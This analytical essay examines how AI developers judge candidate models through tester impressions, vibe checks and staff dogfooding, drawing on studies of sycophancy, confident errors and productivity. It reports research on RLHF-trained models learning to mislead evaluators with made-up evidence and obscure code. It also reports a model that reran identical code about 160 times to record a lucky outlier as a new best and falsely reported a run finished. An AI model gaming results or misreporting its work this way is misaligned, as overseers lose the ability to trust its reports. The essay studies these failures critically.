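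Small choices can add up over many rounds. The Illinois breeders selected for oil for more than a century, and by 2004 the average oil content had risen from 4.7% to 22.1%. Suppose a developer makes ten releases in a row, each time choosing from five near-equal finalists built on the last winner, with as much variation as before. The ten choices supply only 23 bits, but they raise fluency by 5.3 standard deviations and quality by 0.6. If the developer instead retrains from the recipe each time, and only half of the variation in fluency comes from the recipe, fluency rises by about 2.7 standard deviations, which is still very noticeable. The developer's other work would probably raise quality much more than the vibe checks do, but it might do nothing to stop the change in style.

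### Which assumptions matter most

The correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 are guesses, and how much real testers favour fluent text would have to be measured. The gains in the first example are proportional to the correlations, so if a tester's impressions correlated only 0.2 with quality, the gain in quality would be 0.23 standard deviations instead of 0.58.

The calculation also assumes that quality and fluency are unrelated. If better candidates also tend to be more fluent, favouring fluency helps select for quality. It works against quality if the more fluent candidates tend to be worse, perhaps because training for style has weakened something else. With near-equal finalists and the same weights, a correlation of about −0.38 between quality and fluency would cancel the gain in quality. At −0.5, the favourite would on average be slightly worse than a candidate picked at random.

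A fixed set of weights is a simplification too, because testers vary in both their questions and their standards. Itzhak and colleagues simulated this by having language models rewrite coding problems for particular kinds of user and judge the answers from that user's point of view. For a beginner, the preference between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B reversed, as the win rate went from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the rewritten ones. If testers' tastes differ, averaging removes some of the bias along with the noise, but it does not remove a bias that nearly all of them share.

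A bell curve is a less safe assumption for quality than for most traits of corn, because occasionally a candidate is badly broken. Some of the rewritten instructions in Hu and Tang's experiment were, and the bell-curve version of the formula overestimated how much of a winner's lead would last there. The average gain is also a poor measure of how well testers spot a broken candidate, which is often what a company most wants from them.

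### A veto in numbers

Suppose that 10% of candidates have a serious fault. Testers object to 60% of the faulty candidates and, by mistake, to 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

| | Testers object | Testers pass it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Among the 850 candidates that pass, 40 are faulty, so a pass lowers the risk of a fault from 10% to 4.7%. An objection raises it to 40%, since 60 of the 150 candidates that draw one are faulty. Most objections are therefore mistaken, even with fairly good testers. Dropping a candidate after an objection is still worthwhile if the harm from releasing a faulty one would be more than 1.5 times the benefit of releasing a sound one.

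In this example, the testers' verdict provides on average only about 0.09 bits of information about whether a candidate is faulty. Yet acting on it more than halves the risk that a released model is faulty, which helps more than picking a favourite among near-equal finalists. This suggests that testers may be more useful for stopping bad candidates than for ranking good ones.

The figures depend heavily on how common faults are. If only 1% of candidates were faulty, the same testers' objections would be right less than 6% of the time, and the company might soon start ignoring them. At the original fault rate of 10%, a candidate that also passed a second, equally good team would have a 2.1% risk of being faulty if the two teams made their mistakes independently. But colleagues who have read the same guidelines and try similar prompts tend to miss the same faults, so a second team would reduce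 the risk by less than this.

### Faults that rarely show

Testers can only object to behaviour they see. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A small team might need several days to hold 500 conversations. The team would then have a 39% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, and a 5% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour, the team would need about 30,000 conversations.

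A popular product with ten million conversations a day reaches that number quickly, and a one-in-10,000 fault appears about 1,000 times on the first day. Testers also have to recognise a fault when it appears. If they notice a one-in-1,000 fault only half the time, their chance of catching it in 500 conversations drops from 39% to 22%.

The formula treats conversations as random draws, but good testers choose them deliberately. A fault that appears once in 10,000 ordinary conversations may appear in half of those with a user who claims to be a prophet. A tester who thinks of trying that could find the fault in minutes, while one who doesn't could have thousands of conversations about cooking and spreadsheets without seeing it.

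## Whether impressions favour agreeable, fluent and impressive models

A tester who has a few hundred ordinary conversations with a candidate model will miss most rare faults but will see its manner in every answer. Nobody has published a measurement of how much that manner influences an AI company's staff. Researchers have mostly studied users and paid raters, who tend to prefer models that take their side and to miss errors in confident writing. It is less clear whether experienced testers share these weaknesses.

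### Taking the user's side

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly usually has no correct answer to check the reply against, so they can judge it only by whether it sounds sensible. A reply that takes their side is likely to sound sensible to them, and it is also pleasant to hear.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how sycophancy affects people's opinion of a model. In one experiment, 804 people each read about a conflict from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They imagined being the poster and read an AI's reply that either defended or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable,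 and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

In both experiments, participants rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. They also trusted the supportive model more, and some called it objective or fair, about as often as they did the critical model. But people who had discussed their own conflicts with the supportive model were more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends.

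A 9% gap is modest, given that one model always took the user's side and the other always blamed them. Two candidates from slightly different recipes would differ much less. The critical model may also have been unfair to some people in the live conversations, since nobody had established who was at fault. The supportive model was realistic, though, in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

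*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment more like a vibe check. Its 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6%, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who picked it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A tester asked to find the most useful model might therefore have chosen differently.

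### How much flattery people like

Approval doesn't keep rising as a model becomes more flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, two versions were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the objective version was told to put accuracy first, stay respectful and change its position only if the user offered a good reason. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales. Naveed and Fain separately measured how often each version still gave the right answer after repeated arguments for a wrong one.

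| Version | Right answers after repeated pressure | Respect, compared with objective version | Satisfaction, compared with objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective version was the most accurate under pressure and the least liked. But the strongly sycophantic version, which nearly always ended up with a wrong answer, got no better ratings than the baseline. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small preference for extra flattery that an A/B test with many thousands of users would detect. The baseline was also fairly sycophantic. On questions with two possible answers, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for a neutral model.

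People may think less of an AI once its flattery becomes obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants trusted an AI more and thought it more competent when its replies were neutral or affirming than when they were critical or sycophantic.

If testers react this way, they will reject a candidate that flatters too much, but they will also mark down one that is franker than the current model. Selection would then keep flattery at a level people find comfortable. This fits the history of GPT-4o, whose early testers apparently liked the mildly flattering GG, while the more flattering HH felt off to some of OpenAI's experts.

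The same preferences can also shape a model during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link people's preferences to a tilt in the reward and then to a drift in the model's behaviour. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and tone separately, so the objective version may have lost points for how it disagreed rather than for disagreeing. In a second experiment, the four versions gave 198 people feedback on their emails. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, so the objective version's independence brought no measurable benefit.

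### Agreement that nobody notices

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of agreement. The researchers designed two chatbots to behave alike unless the user had a misconception, which one endorsed and the other corrected. Twenty-four students who were fairly new to machine learning used both chatbots, one for each of two programs containing four planted errors. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

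The sample is too small to prove that people have no preference. But the result suggests that agreement could also survive a vibe check because testers don't notice it. It could then spread as a correlated response to selection for some quality they do like.

None of these participants tested models for a living. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference for support did not vary significantly with age, personality, attitudes to AI or how often people used AI. However, they measured people's knowledge of AI by counting how many models they had heard of, which doesn't show whether they had studied sycophancy professionally.

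Testers who invent their quarrels may also favour supportive replies, even though they have no feelings at stake. In the experiment with Reddit stories, participants preferred the supportive reply by the same 9% when the conflict was a stranger's, although the researchers had asked them to imagine it as their own.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Checking a fact can take several minutes, so a rater in a hurry may rely instead on how confident an answer sounds, which is obvious at once. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested for this effect in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now obsolete. They told the models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, marked errors in the answers and were advised to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked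 300 answers themselves.

| Style | Answers in which crowd workers saw a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if the crowd workers were right every time they saw an error, they caught only about 57% of the faulty answers in the cautious style and 9% in the assertive style. The researchers' 300 answers covered five styles, including simple and complex language, so each of their percentages comes from about 60 answers or fewer. With samples this small, the assertive answers may not have contained more errors than the ordinary ones, but chance can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

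The crowd workers' ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This is well above the 0.4 assumed for fluency in the imaginary choice among five candidates, but it probably overstates the effect on a real choice. The instructions made the answers differ in style far more than answers from one company's finalists would. The instructions also affected quality directly, since the models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%.

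A bad impression of one quality can affect ratings of others, just as a good one can. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that models had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. If a candidate irritates a tester in the first few minutes, the tester may likewise find more faults in everything it does afterwards.

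### A benchmark that rewards flair

Developers sometimes select for a style they dislike. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges the quality of chat answers. In an appendix to *Olmo 3* (2025), apparently written as a parody of chatbot prose, the Ai2 team explains why it keeps using this test. It says that most people enjoy answers with "a bit of flair", and that bold text and lists can help a reader skim, though models often overdo them. The team doesn't love the style of the highest-scoring models, but it concludes that it is "incentivized to maximize the benchmark" because it is a small laboratory that needs the attention a high score brings, and because few other tests measure how well a model chats.

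Ai2's staff preferred less flair, while answers with more of it scored better on the automated test. Choosing by impression alone might therefore have given Ai2 a plainer model. More flair did not have to mean less ability. In one development run, preference training raised the AlpacaEval score from 29.8 to 45.4 and the MATH score from 56.2 to 67.3, though the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 82.1 to 79.3.

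### Style without knowledge

In March 2025, the writer Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case*, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that a better personality is an easy way to game a vibe check of intelligence. Ruthenis guessed that this mostly explained the popularity of "Sonnet 3.5.1", a nickname for an update to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some summaries from Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool, had also seemed intelligent and dense with information to Ruthenis at first, but that impression disappeared when Ruthenis decided that most of them were ordinary "AI slop" underneath.

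The guess about Sonnet is hard to check, since users may also have liked the model for its programming. But there is experimental evidence that a model can sound more knowledgeable without knowing more. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they came close to matching it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of up to 13 billion weights in the same way. About 70 crowd workers compared an imitation model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The quality initially surprised the researchers too.

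Targeted tests gave different results. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest base model scored 20, and training it on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers lowered its score to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The trained model had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and it learned to use lists in most of the places where ChatGPT did. One of its answers, about two reinforcement learning methods, was completely wrong but had the same layout as ChatGPT's, from the opening paragraph to the closing summary.

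The good first impression had some basis, because the imitation models followed instructions far better than the base models. An automated judge would not have solved the problem, since GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' when Gudibande and colleagues had it make the same comparisons.

Gudibande and colleagues' pessimism about imitation has held up less well than their findings about raters. They thought that broadly matching ChatGPT would take better base models or an enormous amount of imitation data, and developers have since used both. The worked examples for one small OLMo 3 model, largely drawn from other models' outputs, total about 45 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is some 300 times the largest collection Gudibande and colleagues used. Training on another model's answers can therefore transfer ability as well as style, and a tester can't tell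 from a familiar, polished style alone how much ability came with it.

### Training that makes errors harder to see

The imitation models had copied their confident style from ChatGPT. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can also become more misleading through ordinary training on human approval. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using reward signals meant to imitate human judgement. For question answering, they tried one reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because their evaluators tended to write simple tests.

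Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with Python experience then judged whether answers were correct. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten minutes for a program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers that people approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
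| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The evaluators spent as much time as before on the reading questions and slightly more on the programs, so they had not become careless. When the model had been trained on verdicts about arguments, they misjudged 58.5% of its reading answers, which is worse than chance.

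The reading model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model's code was harder to follow and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. Recipes that use a program to check maths and code should therefore have less of this problem, if the checks are thorough. No such program exists for essays or personal advice, where preferences remain a common source of reward.

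*The Policy Cliff*, a theoretical paper, describes the change as a leap to a persuasive style that is the best response to a flawed reward, rather than gradual progress towards the intended behaviour. If this is right, two recipes with nearly the same reward signals could produce candidates of which one is much more misleading than the other.

A vibe check comes after this training, so the model may have already adapted its answers to the way people check them. Suppose raters skip long calculations and the model learns to put its mistakes there. A tester who also skips long calculations would catch few of those mistakes, however many conversations they have. Reading or running the calculations would help much more.

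### Whether experts are harder to fool

Wen and colleagues warn that developers, themselves included, can also be misled when they spot-check a few answers. But they did not use professional testers or compare evaluators of different skill levels. A company could reasonably reply that its staff can verify answers in the fields they know.

There is good evidence that careful checking catches errors. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in the assertive answers about 11 times as often as the crowd workers did. Epoch AI's staff also found serious faults when they graded leading models on tasks from their own jobs. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) argues that domain expertise lets people detect and correct sycophancy, while novices unknowingly reinforce errors, but its argument is conceptual.

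Partial expertise is not enough, however. The programming students could run the code they were judging, but they still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Testers also cannot be experts in everything that users ask about. Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, adds that it is hard to compare two models that are both better than the judge. For example, an average chess player would lose to the programs of the early 1980s and, without an objective measure, might think computer chess had stopped improving then. The problem gets worse as models improve, especially where no program can check the answer.

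Another reply is that professional testers have days rather than ten minutes. The evidence on this point is mostly indirect. Wen and colleagues took their answer key for the reading task from people who had no time limit, so careful readers can answer the questions correctly, but those people had not seen the trained model's arguments. Ruthenis's enthusiasm for Deep Research faded with use.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers scored research ideas from AI and from people on a scale of 1 to 10, first as proposals and again after researchers had carried them out. The AI ideas began with higher scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, then lost between one and two points on each. Scores for the human ideas barely changed, except for a drop of 0.63 in the overall score. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that effectiveness scores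 in this study fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for AI ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for human ideas, leaving the AI ideas behind by a margin that was not statistically significant.

Early enthusiasm was a particularly poor guide, since the AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting as proposals tended to seem less exciting after execution. The experiment tested ideas, not candidate models, but a tester who admires a model's plan without carrying it out is in a similar position to those reviewers.

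A few days may still be too short to judge a model. Goedecke recalls that people were very negative about GPT-5 at its launch. Three months later, Goedecke thought it was very strong for programming and preferred its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, to the alternatives. In Goedecke's experience, people can't tell whether a model's solution is any good unless they work on the same problem themselves. Few testers can do that for each of five candidates before a launch. Even long experience does not guarantee accurate judgment, since developers have misjudged how much AI tools speed up their own work.

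It is also plausible that people who know about sycophancy and confident errors will guard against them, but this claim has the least evidence. Cheng and colleagues suggest only that preferences may shift once people can see the flattery. A company could test this by giving its testers two versions of one model that differ only in tone or agreement, without saying which is which, and repeating the comparison after a warning. No developer has published such a trial, although it would be easy to prepare, since Naveed and Fain created their versions with written instructions alone.

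The GPT-4o update is the only public case in which experts seem to have resisted flattery better than users. It is real evidence, but it involves only a few testers and an extreme model. Ordinary people also lose trust in an AI when its flattery becomes excessive, so the testers may not have needed special expertise to react as they did. They might have done no better than users with a less flattering model.

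Experts can also judge a model too harshly for a style they have learned to distrust. Goedecke would struggle to see a model with GPT-4o's conversational manner as very smart, while acknowledging that it could be in principle. Testers who react the same way might reject the most capable of five candidates because it was chatty, just as GPT-5's first users were slow to recognise its strengths.

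## Whose experience dogfooding represents

Dogfooding lets employees use a new model for weeks before customers get it, on work whose results they need. But most employees of an AI company are technical people doing technical work, sometimes with a version of the product that nobody else has. People can also misjudge how much a model helps them, even when they are experienced.

### What weeks of use add

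Some faults only become visible in long tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that the company did not release to the public, describes an employee who asked for a tutorial on adapting graphics-processor optimisations to another kind of chip. The model produced a long document with interactive figures, which might well have impressed a tester who only skimmed it. Over 38 turns, the employee kept finding factual errors in it, even after asking the model twice to check its facts. The model also mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished.

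In another case, an employee asked the model to make some code run faster. When it had finished optimising, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one outlier as a new best. The result alone would have looked like a small success, and somebody had to read the model's notes to see how it was produced.

Regular users can also learn where a model is unreliable by meeting the same kind of failure every few days. A single failure is weak evidence, since every model fails sometimes. People who have used the previous model for months can also recognise improvements that a newcomer would miss. For example, testers who knew earlier Claude models well said that those models would admit to a bad habit and then immediately repeat it, and that Mythos Preview was the first they had seen correct the habit after admitting it.

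Early impressions can also be too enthusiastic. In the first weeks of internal use, employees made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Longer use alone might not have revealed this. Anthropic also acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, so it would not have noticed contributions that people underrated.

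Even within one company, people's experience of a model depends on how they work. Employees who gave Mythos Preview a goal and left it alone for hours found it a large improvement. Some who worked alongside it at the keyboard thought it too slow and got less out of it. If most of a company's staff work one way and most of its customers the other, the two groups can disagree about which candidate is better and both be right about their own work.

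### Feeling faster and being faster

A trial by the research group METR shows how wrong people can be about how much AI tools help them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

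Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

The programmers had done many tasks under both conditions and still got the direction of the effect wrong. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so they never saw how long a task would have taken under the other condition. Experts in machine learning and economics also got the direction wrong, predicting that completion time would fall by 38% and 39% respectively.

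The slowdown finding is now out of date. It applied to early-2025 tools and to programmers who already knew their projects extremely well. The estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) wrote soon afterwards that it suspected the slowdown might not hold generally, and that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and by February 2026 had data from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI seemed to cut the time needed by 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than these estimates, because many of the people and tasks that would have shown it were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if they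 had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants kept back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore considers it likely that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

The problem that spoiled this experiment also affects dogfooding. Some programmers told METR that they had changed what they worked on to suit the strengths of AI agents. Employees who dogfood a model can do the same, and may stop giving it the kinds of task it has failed. Their work then becomes an increasingly easy test for the model. They may also miss an improvement in a new candidate, because they no longer try tasks the old model could not do.

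People also give different estimates of how much AI helps depending on what they are asked. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The answers can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project didn't need one.

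Some of the highest answers were probably too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates. If so, telling employees about the gap between felt and measured benefit might make their reports more accurate. But METR's staff may have over-corrected, or their work may have suited AI less well.

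This evidence is less damaging to comparisons between candidates than it first appears, because the programmers compared working with AI to working without it, while a developer wants to know which of two models is better. If employees overestimate the benefit of every candidate by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. It changes only if some candidates create a stronger illusion of progress than others, perhaps because they start writing code sooner or describe their results more positively. Nobody has measured whether this happens with candidates from one company. A developer could test it by randomly assigning two candidates to its staff's tasks and timing the work.

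### How system cards use staff opinion

Anthropic has published its technical employees' estimates of how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. The geometric mean was about 4 times. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

That number is hard to interpret. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic has not published the wording of the question or how long people spent on it. Read strictly, the number means Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work into each hour. The post treats this as very unlikely and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. Staff may instead have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim if they would not have done all of those tasks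 without it.

Anthropic also qualifies the figure in the system card, arguing that faster individual work does not speed up research by the same factor, partly because testing ideas also requires computing power. It estimates that overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people on the strengths and limitations of Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects that fewer people would have given these answers if it had discussed the ambiguous question with them, as happened with the previous model.

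The system card gives such impressions more weight in some parts than in others. Its "Impressions" chapter on Mythos Preview collects remarks from staff in different roles. The staff describe the model as an opinionated collaborator, funnier than its predecessors and fond of the word "wedge". Anthropic tells readers to treat these remarks as illustrations and not to weigh them against the formal evaluations. It added the chapter because the public would not be able to try the model and form their own impressions.

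Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic bases a safety decision mainly on staff experience. Its policy sets a threshold for models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold mainly because employees had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, gives the same reason and calls it the most significant factor in the judgement about replacement. Anthropic had stopped running many of its older automated tests for this purpose because recent models had exceeded the best human scores on them.

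Staff are probably more reliable on whether the model can do their job than on how much it raises their productivity. If people tend to overestimate how much a model helps them, their view that it still can't do their job is more credible. They can also cite specific failures, such as guesses stated as facts and exaggerated claims of completeness. METR also tested Mythos 5.1 and found it weaker than experts on the tasks that needed the most judgement, which fits what an Anthropic researcher told METR in an interview. Still, the conclusion suits Anthropic, which conceded in the earlier card that the basis for this kind of judgement is inherently hard to show to outsiders.

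Staff impressions also affected how Anthropic read a test score. In CoBench, an internal benchmark, a model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at some past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic suggested that this might be a quirk of the test, because its staff felt that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for such work. It noted that Mythos 5.1's investigations in the test tended to be shorter.

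That could be right, since the difference was small and a benchmark can easily underrate a model that staff use in other ways. But a model that stops investigating sooner might feel quicker to work with, even when it misses the cause. The system card doesn't describe how employees formed their view, so we can't tell whether they noticed something the benchmark missed or made the same kind of mistake as METR's programmers.

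OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a way to use staff experience without relying on opinion. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex and counted serious misaligned behaviour. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could replay the same tasks with each of five candidates, which no employee has time to do. But the tasks would still come from OpenAI's staff, and a replay can't show how a person would have reacted to a different answer.

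More capable models also make dogfooding risky. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and restricted access at first before making it more widely available as a coding agent. These are sensible precautions for a model that can find and exploit security flaws on its own, but they leave ordinary employees less time to discover faults before launch.

### Users who are not like the staff

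A survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic found that teams used Claude in different ways. Security staff used it to analyse unfamiliar code, while alignment and safety staff used it to build visualisations. This variety helps expose different faults, but all of it is technical work by people who know AI well.

In their simulation, Itzhak and colleagues had language models judge answers on behalf of four invented users with different levels of expertise. If only one of the two models being compared solved a problem correctly, that model won. Otherwise, the simulated user's preferences decided the winner. The table shows how often the first model in each pair won, on the original problems and on the versions rewritten for each user.

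| Simulated user | GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, original | Same pair, rewritten | Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B, original | Same pair, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 77% | 54% | 54% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 53% | 62% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 38% | 54% |

On the original problems, the advanced developer nearly always preferred GPT-5.1 and the beginner almost never did. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short answer with just the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length like a tutor. A company choosing between these two models based on its most experienced programmers' preferences would have picked the one that beginners disliked.

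Rewriting the problems to indicate who was asking and what they wanted made the users' results more similar, apparently because GPT-5.1 adapted to this information. Rephrasing the problems without adding anything about the user barely changed the results. An experienced employee who tells the model exactly what kind of answer to give may therefore never see how it treats a beginner who doesn't know what to ask for.

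The Qwen results are probably a better guide to choosing between candidates, because the two models come from the same family. Users differed much less on these models, and rewriting the problems changed the win rate by at most 16 points. The advanced developer's preference still reversed, from the smaller model on the original problems to the larger one on the rewritten problems.

The models judging the first pair included the two being compared, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. Six graduate students checked some of the judgements for other pairs. They agreed with the judging models 89% of the time on original problems, but the check was inconclusive on rewritten ones. The researchers had also filtered out cases where the judging models disagreed too much, and the students were only imagining what a beginner would prefer. The experiment makes a plausible case that expertise can reverse a preference,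 but measuring how often this happens would require real beginners.

A company can easily vary its testers' programming experience by recruiting some beginners, but covering vulnerable users is much harder. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a company drew 200 testers at random from its users, it would have about a 13% chance (1 − 0.9993²⁰⁰) of including at least one such person. It would need about 4,300 testers for a 95% chance. At the same rate, a product with 100 million users would have 70,000 such users.

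A company's staff are not a random sample either. Someone in a severe crisis is unlikely to be at work testing software, so the real chance of including such a person among 200 employees is probably lower than 13%. Even if one took part, they might not object to the model. The people who emailed Sam Altman in March 2025 about how well ChatGPT understood them would have rated it favourably.

Developers have to cover these users in some other way. Anthropic had a clinical psychiatrist assess Mythos Preview, and the findings agreed with the staff's impression that it responded well to emotional prompts. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. Both methods can miss things that happen to real people over months, but they at least address a group that dogfooding almost entirely leaves out.

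### When staff use a different version

Even an employee who works exactly like a customer may be using a different product, because the same weights can behave differently depending on the instructions, settings, surrounding software and hardware.

Twice within a year, customers noticed a decline in Claude's quality before Anthropic could explain it. The first case began in August 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked poorer responses more often than it should have. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the problem as resolved on 17 September.

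Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks only the final result can miss them. Privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read customers' conversations, especially those the customer had not submitted as feedback. Few customers would want the company to drop those rules, but they gave staff limited access to the experience they most needed to see.

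In spring 2026, complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became loud enough for the press to report them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, covered them on 14 April, nine days before the company published its findings. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces them to three changes:

| Date | Change | What went wrong | Corrected |
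|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default, to cut delays | Users found the model less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Removal of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour's break | A bug removed it again on every later turn, so the model became forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction to keep text short | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

Anthropic's staff had used or tested all of this. Anthropic misjudged the trade-off in the default setting. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. It thought this was worthwhile, but many customers disagreed. The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and dogfooding. Anthropic tested the instruction to be brief internally for weeks.

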